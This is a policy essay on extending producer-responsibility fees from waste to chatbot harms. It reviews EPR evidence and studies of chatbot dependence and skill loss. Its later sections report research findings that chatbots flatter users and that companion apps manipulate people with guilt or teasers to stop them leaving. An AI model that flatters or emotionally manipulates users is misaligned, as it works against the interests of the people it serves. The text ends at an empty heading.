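# Extending Producer Responsibility to the Social Effects of Conversational AI

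## How producer responsibility works and what it would need to work for chatbots

Extended producer responsibility (EPR) is a policy that makes producers pay for or organise the handling of their products after consumers have used them. Governments apply it mainly to electronics, packaging, tyres and vehicles. Before such schemes existed, local councils usually dealt with discarded products at taxpayers' expense, and the companies that had designed them took no part.

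A chatbot is a conversational AI system, built on a large language model, that people talk or write to. Its effects can last after people stop using it. Some people come to depend on a chatbot, some believe false answers, and widespread use of similar systems may make people's writing and thinking more alike. An extended producer responsibility (EPR) scheme for chatbots would pass part of the cost of these effects to the firms that build and sell them. It could change how those firms design chatbots only if regulators can measure the harms, put a price on them and divide the cost among developers.

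### What the definitions cover

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has issued guidance on extended producer responsibility (EPR) since 2001. Its updated manual for governments, *Extended Producer Responsibility* (2016), describes EPR as extending a producer's responsibility to the stage after the consumer has finished with the product. The OECD's policy paper *Extended Producer Responsibility* (2024) describes it more broadly, making producers responsible for their products along "the entire lifecycle".

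European law is narrower. The European Union's Waste Framework Directive, *Directive 2008/98/EC* (2008), requires producers to pay for, or both pay for and organise, the management of a product once it becomes waste. It defines waste as a substance or object that its holder discards, intends to discard or has to discard. A conversation with a chatbot leaves no such waste, so a chatbot scheme in Europe would need a new legal basis. The OECD's 2024 wording could cover such a scheme, although the OECD wrote it with physical goods in mind.

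The OECD distinguishes between financial EPR, in which public bodies collect used products and recover the cost from producers, and operational EPR, in which producers run the collection themselves, usually through a producer responsibility organisation (PRO). A PRO carries out the legal duties of many producers and charges them fees. The OECD regards these fees as payment for a service rather than a tax, and the European Union caps them at the cost of providing waste services efficiently. The amount a scheme can raise therefore depends on the cost of dealing with used products, which may differ greatly from the cost of the damage they do.

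### One bottle in the British scheme

Suppose a large drinks company sells lemonade in the United Kingdom in glass bottles that weigh 250 grams each. It must first register with one of four environmental regulators. According to the official guidance *How to register for EPR for packaging as a large producer*, the deadline to register for 2026 was 1 October 2025. The company can hire a compliance scheme, an approved intermediary, to report its data and pay its registration fee, but it must pay its waste disposal fees itself.

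Twice a year the company reports how many tonnes of each packaging material it has supplied, and how recyclable that material is under an official method. The regulators check the figures. According to its operational plan, PackUK (2026), the scheme's administrator, then estimates what councils spend on household packaging, uses a cost model to assign that spending to glass, plastic, paper and other materials, and spreads the result over the tonnes that producers have reported. The 2025–26 rate for glass was £192 a tonne, according to the government's *Year 2 illustrative waste disposal fees*, or about 4.8p for the lemonade bottle.

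The customer drinks the lemonade and puts the bottle out for recycling, and the council collects it. PackUK bills the drinks company and pays the council. The company also has to buy recycling notes, which are tradable evidence of recycling, to meet its separate recycling obligation. For 2026–27 PackUK forecast £1.47 billion in disposal costs, £28 million in administration and £60 million to allow for producers' unpaid bills, or about £1.56 billion in all.

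The regulators and PackUK share enforcement, with PackUK sending warning letters and pursuing debts. In the first year PackUK needed £1.523 billion but invoiced £1.46 billion, because it expected late registrants to make up the difference. If a free rider sells covered products without registering or paying, other producers or the government must cover its share. Honest mistakes can also affect other producers, because the fees must recover a set cost. A large correction to one company's tonnage can change what every other company owes, so PackUK has had to limit how often it recalculates.

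### Two aims from the beginning

In *Extended Producer Responsibility in Cleaner Production* (2000), the Swedish researcher Thomas Lindhqvist traces the formal concept to a report he and Karl Lidgren wrote for Sweden's environment ministry in 1990. Germany's Waste Law of 1986 had already given the federal government power to order take-back and deposit schemes, and the government published a draft packaging ordinance in June 1990. *Extended Producer Responsibility*, an encyclopaedia entry by the think tank Hot or Cool, treats the final ordinance of 1991 as the first time a country put the concept into practice. By 2016 the OECD had counted about 400 schemes, nearly three quarters of them set up since 2001.

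EPR is meant to move the cost of waste treatment from taxpayers to producers and to give producers a reason to design products that cause less trouble later. Lindhqvist considered design the main point. He argued that the incentive comes from tying costs to the individual manufacturer, so that a company that improves its product pays less. Collective schemes weaken that tie, and Hot or Cool observes that in practice EPR often becomes just a way to fund waste treatment. A chatbot scheme could likewise end up paying for clinics or media literacy classes without changing the chatbots.

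Lindhqvist also separated five forms that the responsibility can take:

- liability for proven damage;
- economic responsibility for costs such as collection and recycling;
- physical responsibility for handling the product;
- continued ownership of the product;
- a duty to supply information about it.

Some forms of producer responsibility transfer to chatbots more easily than others. Disclosure and liability need little adaptation. Many chatbot firms already retain ownership, keeping the model on their own servers and selling only access to it. But while a manufacturer that leases out a photocopier gets the worn-out machine back, a chatbot firm does not take back a user's lost skills or false beliefs.

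### Externalities, internalities and the fee

Without EPR, neither the buyer nor the seller of a bottle of lemonade pays directly for collecting the empty bottle. That expense is an externality, a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. An internality is a cost that users impose on their future selves and do not fully take into account, such as a smoker's later illness. To internalise a cost is to make the firm that causes it bear it, so that the firm considers it when making decisions. The polluter-pays principle makes it a policy rule that whoever causes pollution should pay to deal with it.

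The resulting incentive can be small. At £192 a tonne, a company that trims the lemonade bottle from 250 to 200 grams saves about 1p in fees on each one. It gains only if the change adds less than that to the cost of making and handling the bottle. The illustrative rates for 2026–27 also vary with recyclability, from £185 to £245 a tonne for glass, a difference of 1.5p on the 250-gram bottle.

The OECD's *Analytical Framework for Evaluating the Costs and Benefits of Extended Producer Responsibility* counted the environmental impact of disposal among the social costs for which producers are responsible. According to the OECD's 2016 guidance, however, EPR alone does not aim to internalise these costs fully, because setting an environmental price for so many kinds of waste is impractical. Pricing loneliness or lost variety is unlikely to be easier than pricing the harm from discarded batteries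 and cardboard. A chatbot scheme might avoid the problem by charging producers for a service, such as treatment for people who have become dependent, but it would then leave out any harm that no service repairs.

### The debate about costs beyond waste

Environmental policymakers have begun to ask whether producers should pay for harm that occurs outside the waste system. The OECD's *New Aspects of EPR*, a November 2023 working paper, examined early attempts to extend EPR to more kinds of product, including textiles and construction materials, and more kinds of impact, including pollution and litter. Andrew Brown and Frithjof Laubinger, who co-wrote the paper with others, presented the work in the Global Action Partnership for EPR's webinar *Responsibility for the circular economy* (2024). They judged that extending EPR to more products that generate waste was largely justified. They were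 more tentative about covering impacts across a product's whole life, and described early adopters as "testing the boundaries".

Cigarette litter is the case closest to chatbots because in both cases the harm arises during use and depends partly on what users do. Cigarette butts are the most common litter in the world, according to Surfrider Foundation Europe's *Single Use Plastics Directive Implementation Assessment Report* (2024). European schemes now charge tobacco manufacturers for cleaning them up, even though smokers drop them. San Francisco had recovered $5 million of its $24 million in litter costs, and Brown and Laubinger listed the difficulties as "how to measure, how to fairly split the bill".

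They also left open whether producers must be able to influence an impact before a government charges them for it, or whether it is enough that the charge raises money for a public purpose. The 2024 OECD policy paper assumes that producers have this influence, through design and waste management. At the same webinar, speakers from Zero Waste Scotland, a publicly owned company, wanted producers to cover environmental costs well beyond disposal. A later OECD study of clothing was cautious about how much EPR can do alone. texfash's *EPR Insufficient in Itself to Address Impacts* reports that the study found governments would also need chemical rules, product standards and measures to change household behaviour.

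### Chatbots and three diffuse harms

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots for work, schoolwork, advice and companionship. The Claims Journal opinion article *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026) describes an explosion in the use of generative AI across demographic groups. A chatbot's developer trains the model, and its deployer offers a product built on that model. One firm may do both.

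Dependence here means emotional or practical reliance on a chatbot that a person finds hard to reduce and that impairs their life or skills. Claims Journal notes that medicine does not formally recognise generative AI as addictive, but also cites data linking heavy use to behaviour and neural patterns associated with addiction. False information covers untrue statements in a chatbot's output that people believe or pass on, whether the model made them up or a user asked for them. Homogenisation means that what people write, say or think becomes less varied because they use the same or similar models. Much of this harm is diffuse, meaning that it is spread thinly over many people and has many causes and no single traceable incident.

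No legislature appears to have passed an EPR law for the social effects of AI, and no scholar appears to have worked out a full scheme. The idea combines the producer fee from waste policy with the argument, now common in chatbot regulation, that a chatbot is a product and its maker should answer for the harm it does. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, built a model bill on that argument, comparing chatbots to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails in a crash (EPIC, 2026). Those comparisons involve an injured person and a faulty object, but an EPR fee requires neither, because producers pay in advance for everything they put on the market. This makes the fee attractive for diffuse harm, but the regulator must find another way to establish what the harm costs and who caused it.

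### Five conditions

EPR suits a chatbot harm if the product's price doesn't include the cost of the harm, the cost can be measured, a producer can be identified, the product's design affects the cost, and the cost can be divided among producers on defensible grounds.

**The harm falls on people outside the sale.** Of the chatbot harms considered here, homogenisation meets this condition best. A student who hands in a bland essay loses little, while any loss of variety affects everyone who reads, hires or argues with people who write that way. False information harms both the user who believes it and others who hear it second-hand. Dependence is mostly an internality, meaning a harm to the customer, although it also burdens families, employers and health services. Governments do regulate internalities, such as those from tobacco, but they have to argue that customers misjudge their own interests,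 which is a more contested claim than that a council has to pay for waste disposal.

**The cost must be measurable.** Packaging schemes can use tonnes of packaging and council budgets. Hours of chatbot use and numbers of messages are easy to count, but they measure exposure, which is a poor guide to harm. A survey that links chatbot use to loneliness does not show how much harm the chatbots did, because lonely people may turn to chatbots and chatbots may also make people lonelier. EPR schemes do create data as they run, and the OECD lists detailed information on products and waste among their results. A chatbot scheme could start with compulsory reporting and add fees later.

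**A producer can be identified.** Waste schemes usually hold responsible the company that places the product on the market, which may be a brand, a retailer or an importer and need not be the manufacturer. Germany's ordinance was aimed mainly at retailers, but Lindhqvist thought it influenced manufacturers very efficiently. This suggests that a charge on deployers might also influence developers. Orphan products, whose producer is unknown, defunct or out of legal reach, are harder to cover. If anyone can download a model and run it at home, there may be no company to charge.

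A fee on chatbot developers can reduce users' dependence only if a chatbot's design affects it. If fewer people become dependent on a chatbot that flatters less or suggests breaks, a fee that falls with better design gives developers a reason to make those changes. If dependence follows from users' isolation whatever the design, the fee only raises revenue. A government would then have to decide whether raising money is reason enough to charge producers for something they cannot influence, a question Brown and Laubinger left open about extending EPR in general.

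**Producer responsibility needs a defensible way to divide the cost.** Packaging producers share a bill by weight and material, at published rates. A person who has become dependent may have used three chatbots, a social network and a video app in the same week. Dividing the cost of that harm requires attribution, which means establishing how much of it chatbots caused and what share belongs to each producer. Regulators could divide the chatbot share by users, hours, revenue or performance in tests, and each method would give a different bill. A formula that counts only users would charge two developers with equal numbers of users the same amount, even if one developer's chatbot gives false answers far more often.

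## Checking what producer responsibility has achieved for waste

Governments want extended producer responsibility to fund waste services, increase collection and recycling, and lead producers to design products that cause fewer problems after use. A scheme can achieve one of these aims without the others. After more than thirty years, there is strong evidence that schemes raise money, mixed evidence that they increase recycling, and weak evidence that they change product design. The effect on design matters most to anyone who hopes to use producer responsibility to change how chatbots work.

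### Money raised

Producers' payments are the easiest result to verify. French packaging producers paid €1.6 billion in 2023, according to the trade publication Packaging Gateway, and PackUK expects to raise about £1.56 billion in Britain in 2026–27.

Most of this money changes who pays for waste but has little effect on the total cost. The British environment ministry expected its new packaging scheme to cost businesses a net £1.2 billion a year in 2019 prices, but put the net benefit to society as a whole at only £1.3 million (Defra, 2022). On those figures, councils and others gain about as much as businesses lose.

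Local authorities say that producers' fees still do not cover the cost of collecting and treating waste, according to a review by the campaign group Zero Waste Europe described in Agence Europe's *European Extended Producer Responsibility system needs to be reviewed and optimised*. Local authorities would benefit from higher fees, but outsiders often cannot check their claim. Reloop (2026), which campaigns for a circular economy, found that many PROs do not publish detailed cost methods, although European law requires them to.

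### Waste collected and recycled

EU countries recycled 42.4% of their plastic packaging waste in 2024, up from 41.6% a year earlier, according to Eurostat's *Plastic packaging waste in the EU* (2026). Between 2014 and 2024, plastic packaging waste grew by 6.1 kg a person and the amount recycled grew by 3.4 kg, so the amount left unrecycled rose by 2.7 kg. Packaging waste of all kinds rose by 19.6 kg a person over the same period, to 181 kg.

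National results differ widely. GAIA (2023), a network that campaigns against waste incineration, notes that France has had EPR since 1992. Yet France recycled only 27.4% of its plastic packaging in 2024, while Latvia recycled 71.0%.

For electronics, Eurostat's *12.3 kg of e-waste per person collected in the EU* (2026) reports that collection rose from 7.3 kg a person in 2015 to 12.3 kg in 2024. Sales of new equipment grew faster, from 18.1 kg to 32.4 kg, so collection fell from 40% to 38% of the same year's sales. This ratio makes collection look worse than it is, because a solar panel sold in 2024 may not become waste for decades.

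In July 2025, the European Commission evaluated its e-waste directive and compared the amount of e-waste collected with the amount Europeans generate. Nearly half was still not collected, and only Bulgaria, Latvia and Slovakia met the EU target, according to Interreg Central Europe's *EU Commission Evaluates WEEE Directive* (2025). The amount collected had risen, but the Commission linked this mainly to growing sales, according to a summary by the Bulgarian Industrial Association, an employers' group. Because the Commission was in effect assessing its own law, its criticisms are more persuasive than its praise.

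Textile schemes are too new to evaluate in the same way in most of the EU. Eurostat's *2.3 million tonnes of textile waste generated in 2024* (2026) provides a baseline. EU countries treated 63% of that waste and recycled 78% of what they treated, so they recycled about half of the total.

### Products redesigned

Packaging has become lighter. In the OECD's *Design for Environment Incentives from Extended Producer Responsibility* (2015), Maarten Dubois and Jef Peeters of the Belgian university KU Leuven cite figures from a federation of packaging PROs showing that a 1.5-litre water bottle became 12% lighter between 2000 and 2010, and a soft-drink can 17% lighter. PROs benefit if their fees get the credit, but drinks companies had other reasons to make bottles lighter, since a lighter bottle takes less plastic to make and less fuel to transport. Dubois and Peeters concluded from earlier case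 studies that EPR contributes to greener design but is "seldom the triggering factor".

In *Extended Producer Responsibility, Packaging Waste Reduction and Eco-design*, Joltreau (2022) tried to isolate the effect of producers' fees on packaging waste. She compared the fees per tonne for four packaging materials with the weight of packaging waste per person in 25 European countries from 1998 to 2015. Most of the fee data came from the price lists of producer responsibility organisations (PROs).

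Joltreau's statistical model gave each material in each country its own baseline, because comparing countries directly would be misleading. A country that drinks a lot of bottled beer, for example, may use a lot of glass whatever its glass fee. The estimate therefore came from changes over time, such as whether a country used less glass packaging after its glass fee rose. The model used the logarithm of the fee, so it measured the response to a proportional increase.

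Joltreau also controlled for the prices of materials and fuel, consumption of packaged goods, and votes for green parties as a rough sign of public concern. Some versions of the model used fees from earlier years, because redesign takes time and the amount of waste can also affect fees.

Higher fees reduced packaging by a very small but statistically significant amount. Joltreau found no systematic switching between materials.

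Many fees from before 2004 were missing from the data, and where several PROs competed in one country, Joltreau assumed that they charged similar amounts. The main fee measure left out charges per item, which only Greece, France and Spain used. The study also measured weight, so it would have missed a bottle that became easier to recycle without becoming lighter, but most fees at the time did not reward that kind of improvement.

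### Why the fees had so little effect

The fees are tiny compared with the product's price. In 2014 the Belgian packaging PRO, Fost Plus, charged €0.1064 per kilogram for PET, the plastic in most drinks bottles, so a producer paid a fee of 0.3 cents for a 28-gram water bottle. Reducing the bottle to that weight from its earlier 31.8 grams would have saved 0.04 cents in fees.

Switching materials saved producers little more. On the same price list, the fee was about 0.45 cents for a 200-gram glass bottle of olive oil and about 0.05 cents for a 13-gram aluminium can. Such a small saving can hardly outweigh differences in manufacturing, transport or appeal to customers.

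Researchers in Canada bought groceries, weighed the empty packaging and worked out the fees. A bag of crisps that sold for 3.33 Canadian dollars carried a fee of about one cent, according to The Packaging School's *EPR for Packaging*. The fee averaged four cents across 17 items in British Columbia.

Fees can be large relative to the cost of the packaging. Dubois and Peeters cite a German fee worth 8% of the cost of an electronic toy's plastic pack. But packaging rarely makes up more than 2% of a product's total cost, according to a brief by Satyajit Bose of Columbia University, summarised in the Northwest Product Stewardship Council's *Economic impacts to consumers from EPR*. The Recycling Partnership, an American non-profit that promotes EPR, funded the brief. If packaging makes up 2% of a product's cost, an 8% fee on the packaging would add 0.16% to that cost.

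Electronics producers usually pay the same flat fee for every model in a category. In the Netherlands, the charge was €45 for any new car, so a manufacturer that made its cars easier to dismantle still paid the same amount.

Flat fees can also shrink as a scheme matures. The Belgian electronics PRO, Recupel, cut its charge on a laptop from €2 in 2002 to €0.05 in 2013, and on a television from €11 to €1. Recycling had become cheaper, recovered materials had become more valuable, and Recupel had begun to spend its reserves. The lower fees saved producers money but removed most of their already small financial incentive to redesign products. The OECD's *Modulated fees for Extended Producer Responsibility schemes (EPR)* also describes the simple price lists of collective schemes as weak incentives, and proposes fees that vary with product design.

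National schemes also have difficulty influencing the design of goods sold worldwide. Dubois and Peeters argue that no phone maker will redesign a handset because of a fee in one small market, whereas food companies already adapt their packaging to local tastes. Most chatbots are like phones in this respect.

Joltreau suggests that even a small fee might matter, because a company has to track its packaging to pay it, and managers who see the figures may look for savings. In Japan, producers of bottled green tea talked to one another and replaced green plastic with clear plastic and a green label, which made the bottles cheaper to collect and recycle. Dubois and Peeters credit EPR with contributing to this change, although the fee did not directly reward it.

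### Why evaluation is difficult

Few researchers have measured the results of EPR. *Are EPR Policies Working?* (2025) announced a literature review by the Environmental Research & Education Foundation (EREF), an American charity that serves the waste industry. The reviewers found fewer than 30 studies that directly evaluated performance, and only about 7% of the studies they examined focused on quantitative measures of effectiveness. PROs hold much of the necessary data and do not publish it.

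The usual evidence compares recycling rates before and after EPR began. EREF notes that packaging recycling rates more than doubled in Belgium and Germany after EPR began, and that recovery in British Columbia rose from about 50% to over 80% between 2014 and 2021. To find out how much of these increases EPR caused, a researcher would need to estimate what would have happened without it. A similar place with no scheme could serve as a control group, but most of Europe adopted schemes, often alongside other recycling policies.

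Differing definitions add to the confusion. Some Canadian provinces divide the tonnes recycled by the tonnes of waste generated, others by the tonnes sold or collected. Under EU law, according to Eurostat, a country can aim to collect either 65% of the average weight of electronics sold in the previous three years or 85% of the e-waste generated. The WEEE Forum, an association of electronics PROs, argues in Recovery's *WEEE Forum calls for overhaul of EU e-waste management policies* that longer product lifetimes and rapid technical change have made the sales-based target meaningless. Its members would benefit from an easier target, but Europe's growing stock of solar panels supports their point.

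The effect of a charge is hard to isolate, as a recent study of Austrian prices illustrates. *Political Interventions to Reduce Single-Use Plastics (SUPs) and Price Effects* (Reichel, 2025) examined producer charges that Austria introduced in 2022 to pay for cleaning up litter. Over the full period after the charge, prices of the affected plastic products were 19 points higher on an index that set February 2022 at 100. Reichel attributes this to producers passing on the charge.

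However, that figure measures only how the prices of the charged products changed, according to the paper's formula. Prices of the Austrian comparison products rose by a similar amount, from about 12 points below the February 2022 level to about 10 points above it, so general inflation could explain most or all of the increase. The charge on cups was €225 a tonne, or about 0.2 cents for a 10-gram cup, which also makes a large effect implausible. Reichel had no data on quantities and so could not test whether people bought fewer of the products or dropped less litter.

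Redesign is harder still to evaluate, because improvements can conflict and EPR may not have caused them. An all-steel car is easy to recycle but burns more fuel than a lighter carbon-fibre one, so someone has to weigh recyclability against fuel use before calling either design greener. Electronics manufacturers told researchers that EPR had influenced their designs, but the economist Margaret Walls pointed out that most of the changes they cited were under way before it began.

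### Cost, prevention and the case for collection

The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank that generally opposes such mandates, criticizes the cost of EPR in *Extended Producer Responsibility*. It acknowledges that Germany's packaging scheme beat its recovery targets, but says the scheme was expensive. Over the same period the United States, which had no national scheme, reduced its packaging per unit of output by more than Germany did. Fees for identical packages varied up to 35-fold between European countries, which the foundation takes as a sign that politics determines the fees.

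The American comparison is close to a control group, but one country is weak evidence, and packaging per unit of output can fall while total packaging grows. The comparison also dates from the German scheme's early years. It is still consistent with Dubois and Peeters's point that companies have reasons other than EPR to use less packaging.

Break Free From Plastic, a network that campaigns against plastic pollution, accepts in *Extended Producer Responsibility Compatible with Planetary Boundaries* that EPR has raised money and, where the law was clear, improved collection. But it objects that waste has kept growing, and that a scheme built around recycling can make pollution seem acceptable to anyone who pays. Nicolas Garnier, director of Amorce, an association of French local authorities and waste professionals, similarly told Resource Recycling (2023) that EPR makes producers more aware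 of waste but does not prevent it.

Eurostat's figures support the critics on the growth of waste, but the totals cannot rule out that waste would have grown even faster without EPR. A scheme that charges producers for recycling also would not necessarily reduce how much people buy.

The Recycling Partnership's *Increasing Recycling Rates with EPR Policy* (2023) defends EPR on its record of collection and recycling. According to Global Recycling's *USA*, the study found recycling rates above 75% in British Columbia, Belgium, Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands, and above 60% in Portugal and Quebec. An advocate of EPR selected these seven places. According to Break Free From Plastic, Uruguay recycled 4% of its packaging in 2022, after 20 years with an EPR law. Clear duties and enforcement seem to matter at least as much as having a law.

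The packaging industry attributes the difference to how schemes are run. The packaging association EUROPEN commissioned CIRCPACK, part of the waste company Veolia, to produce *EPR system performance in the European Union* (2026), which covers all 27 member states. EUROPEN's *New study reveals what makes waste management systems work best for recycling* reports that schemes recycle more effectively where they are transparent and charge separately for each material. EUROPEN concludes that fees should be "smarter, not simply higher", which favours the companies that pay them.

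The defence of producer responsibility is strongest where it does not depend on companies redesigning their products. If a council has to collect bottles anyway, billing the drinks companies relieves taxpayers even if the bottles never change. If the money also pays for collection that would not otherwise exist, it reduces the harm. Whether that justifies the cost depends on the price and quality of the service, so the missing accounts matter.

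### What a flat fee can deliver

In a new scheme, a flat fee will probably raise money if the regulator can find the producers and make them pay. The money can fund a service, and the reporting duty can produce records that did not exist before. The fee may also draw managers' attention to a problem they had ignored, but judging by the evidence from waste, it is unlikely to change products much.

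If a government charged every chatbot developer €1 a year for each user, a developer with ten million users would owe €10 million whether its chatbot encouraged dependence or discouraged it. The developer could lower its bill only by having fewer users, not by redesigning the chatbot. The government could spend the money on treatment or research, and should judge the fee by what that spending achieves.

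A chatbot regulator should also plan the evaluation before it starts charging producers. Waste researchers have struggled for decades with missing baselines and incompatible definitions. The regulator could avoid some of these problems by measuring dependence and false beliefs consistently for a few years beforehand, and by starting the scheme earlier in some regions than in others.

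## Assessing dependence on chatbots

Before a regulator can track dependence on chatbots, it has to decide what to count. Emotional dependence means that a person feels a need for a chatbot and becomes distressed without it. Compulsive use means spending more time with a chatbot than intended, at the expense of health, work or relationships. Skill loss means becoming worse at a task after leaving it to a chatbot. These problems can occur separately. For example, a student with no emotional attachment to a chatbot may forget how to add fractions after leaving that work to it.

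Researchers measure emotional dependence and compulsive use with questionnaires. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which participants rated themselves on both, using separate scales from 1 to 5. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) uses a questionnaire about whether people spend more time with an AI companion than they intended and whether they would become restless or irritable without access to it. These scores are not diagnoses, and there is no agreed score at which a user counts as ill.

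Measuring skill loss requires a performance test. Researchers let some people do a task with AI help, then take the help away and compare their later work with that of people who never had it.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode of conversation (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

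Participants who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, reported more compulsive use, and socialised less. This is the trial's best-known result, but it does not show that longer use caused the harm, because participants chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for people's scores at the start, which reduces the problem but does not remove it, because someone whose life got worse during the month might have turned to the chatbot more.

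On average, loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time spent with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes.

The random assignment allowed firmer comparisons between designs. Among people who used the chatbot for equal amounts of time, those assigned to either voice were less dependent than those assigned to text. But the expressive voice also led people to use the chatbot for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. A comparison at equal times leaves out any harm that a voice does by prolonging use, so it cannot show that voices are safe.

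Personal conversations with chatbots left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended conversations did. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence. Regulators therefore cannot assume that dependence is a concern only for companion apps.

Most participants were far from seriously dependent. Participants averaged 1.45 out of 5 for emotional dependence after the first week, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. The trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours a day.

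### A trial that varied the chatbot's warmth

The best causal evidence about the effects of design comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its replies in a chosen direction. The team multiplied the vector by different amounts to make five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, with replies ranging from cold and formal to warm and inviting friendship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

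People who used the warmer versions scored about 6 points higher, on a 100-point scale, for sadness when conversations ended. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship, yet enjoyed the chatbot's company less over time. They rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

Kirk and colleagues treated wanting the chatbot more over time while enjoying it less as a sign that dependence was forming. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. The researchers estimated that one more person would show it for every 23 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm chatbot also discussed emotional topics.

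That pattern is a warning sign rather than an illness. After four weeks, the groups using warm and cold chatbots did not differ detectably in emotional or social health. The study compared warm chatbots with deliberately cold ones, so the effect relative to an ordinary chatbot may be smaller.

Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions of the chatbot and weaker with the warmest one, which people liked less. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment. A rule that penalised only extreme warmth would not cover the moderate warmth that produced the most attachment.

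### Longer use, and going without

Four weeks is a short time to become dependent. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intense or personal use reported slightly lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person.

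However, this was not an experiment, and nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out. The researchers also measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey. Unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends first and turned to the app afterwards.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block the sites. Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect. That group also met more people in person, but their mood and wider well-being did not change detectably.

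More than four-fifths of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said that during the break they asked friends or colleagues things they would normally have asked a chatbot. Ordinary use may therefore make people a little lonelier by replacing small everyday contacts, even if they feel no attachment to the chatbot. A scheme that counted only dependent users would miss this harm.

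The results should be read with some caution. Participants knew which group they were in, and 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The study also accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most dependent.

### Skill loss

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, participants took a short test on fractions and then worked through 11 problems. About half had an AI assistant that already held the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 71% of them, compared with 77% in the control group.

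An earlier version of the experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its method was biased against the AI group. The researchers excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by using the assistant. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. It also found that people who had used AI skipped more problems, but this difference could have been due to chance.

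How people use the help seems to matter. Participants who mostly asked the assistant for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who mostly asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose their own approach, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between the groups. But Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised study of high-school students, in which a tutor designed to guide students harmed their later maths performance less than ordinary GPT-4 help did.

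In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) varied how easily participants could get AI help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when help was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was taken away. Again, the people who asked may have differed from those who didn't. Still, the experiment suggests that a designer can reduce reliance by making answers slightly harder to get.

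These experiments show that people learn less when AI does the work for them, but not that an experienced accountant or programmer loses an established skill over several years. The sessions in Liu and colleagues' experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. How much a lost skill matters depends on whether anyone needs it. Weak mental arithmetic does little harm when a calculator is at hand, but an employer may suffer serious losses if no one on the staff can spot a chatbot's mistake.

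### The design features under suspicion

In August 2026, Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state's legislature, reviewed the evidence on emotional harm. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026) identifies several features suspected of contributing to such harm, including flattery, human-like presentation, tactics that prolong conversations, and weak ways to disengage.

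JCOTS found little evidence that these features cause emotional harm across the population. Many studies were small, short or unrepresentative, and chatbots change so quickly that older findings may no longer apply. The commission still recommended legislation, because some users had suffered severe harm and because companies hold information that researchers need. It pointed out that scientists still disagree about social media after years of research.

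Several experiments have tested the effects of **flattery**. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot were 10% less willing to make amends, but they trusted it more and were more eager to use it again. A company that makes its chatbot more candid may therefore lose customers, and a fee would have to outweigh that commercial pressure.

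*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment on chatbot flattery with 1,364 people. Users of a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of a neutral one, but the flattered users did not spend less time with other people.

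**Weak ways to disengage** are easier to detect, because the chatbot's reply to a goodbye is on the screen. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps, using GPT-4o to play the user. In 37% of cases the app tried to keep the user there, for example by provoking guilt or hinting at a secret. One app, the wellness companion Flourish, never did this, so a companion can work without such tactics.

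In experiments with 3,300 American adults, chatbot replies meant to keep users from leaving increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The replies also made them more likely to say they would stop using the app. The experiments show that a chatbot can delay a user's departure, but they don't show that repeated delays cause dependence.

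The evidence on human-like presentation is mixed. Warmth increased attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial, but in another trial, Fang and colleagues found that an expressive voice did not increase dependence after they adjusted for time spent using the chatbot. A regulator would have to test particular behaviours, because "human-like" covers too many of them.

### People whom chatbots help

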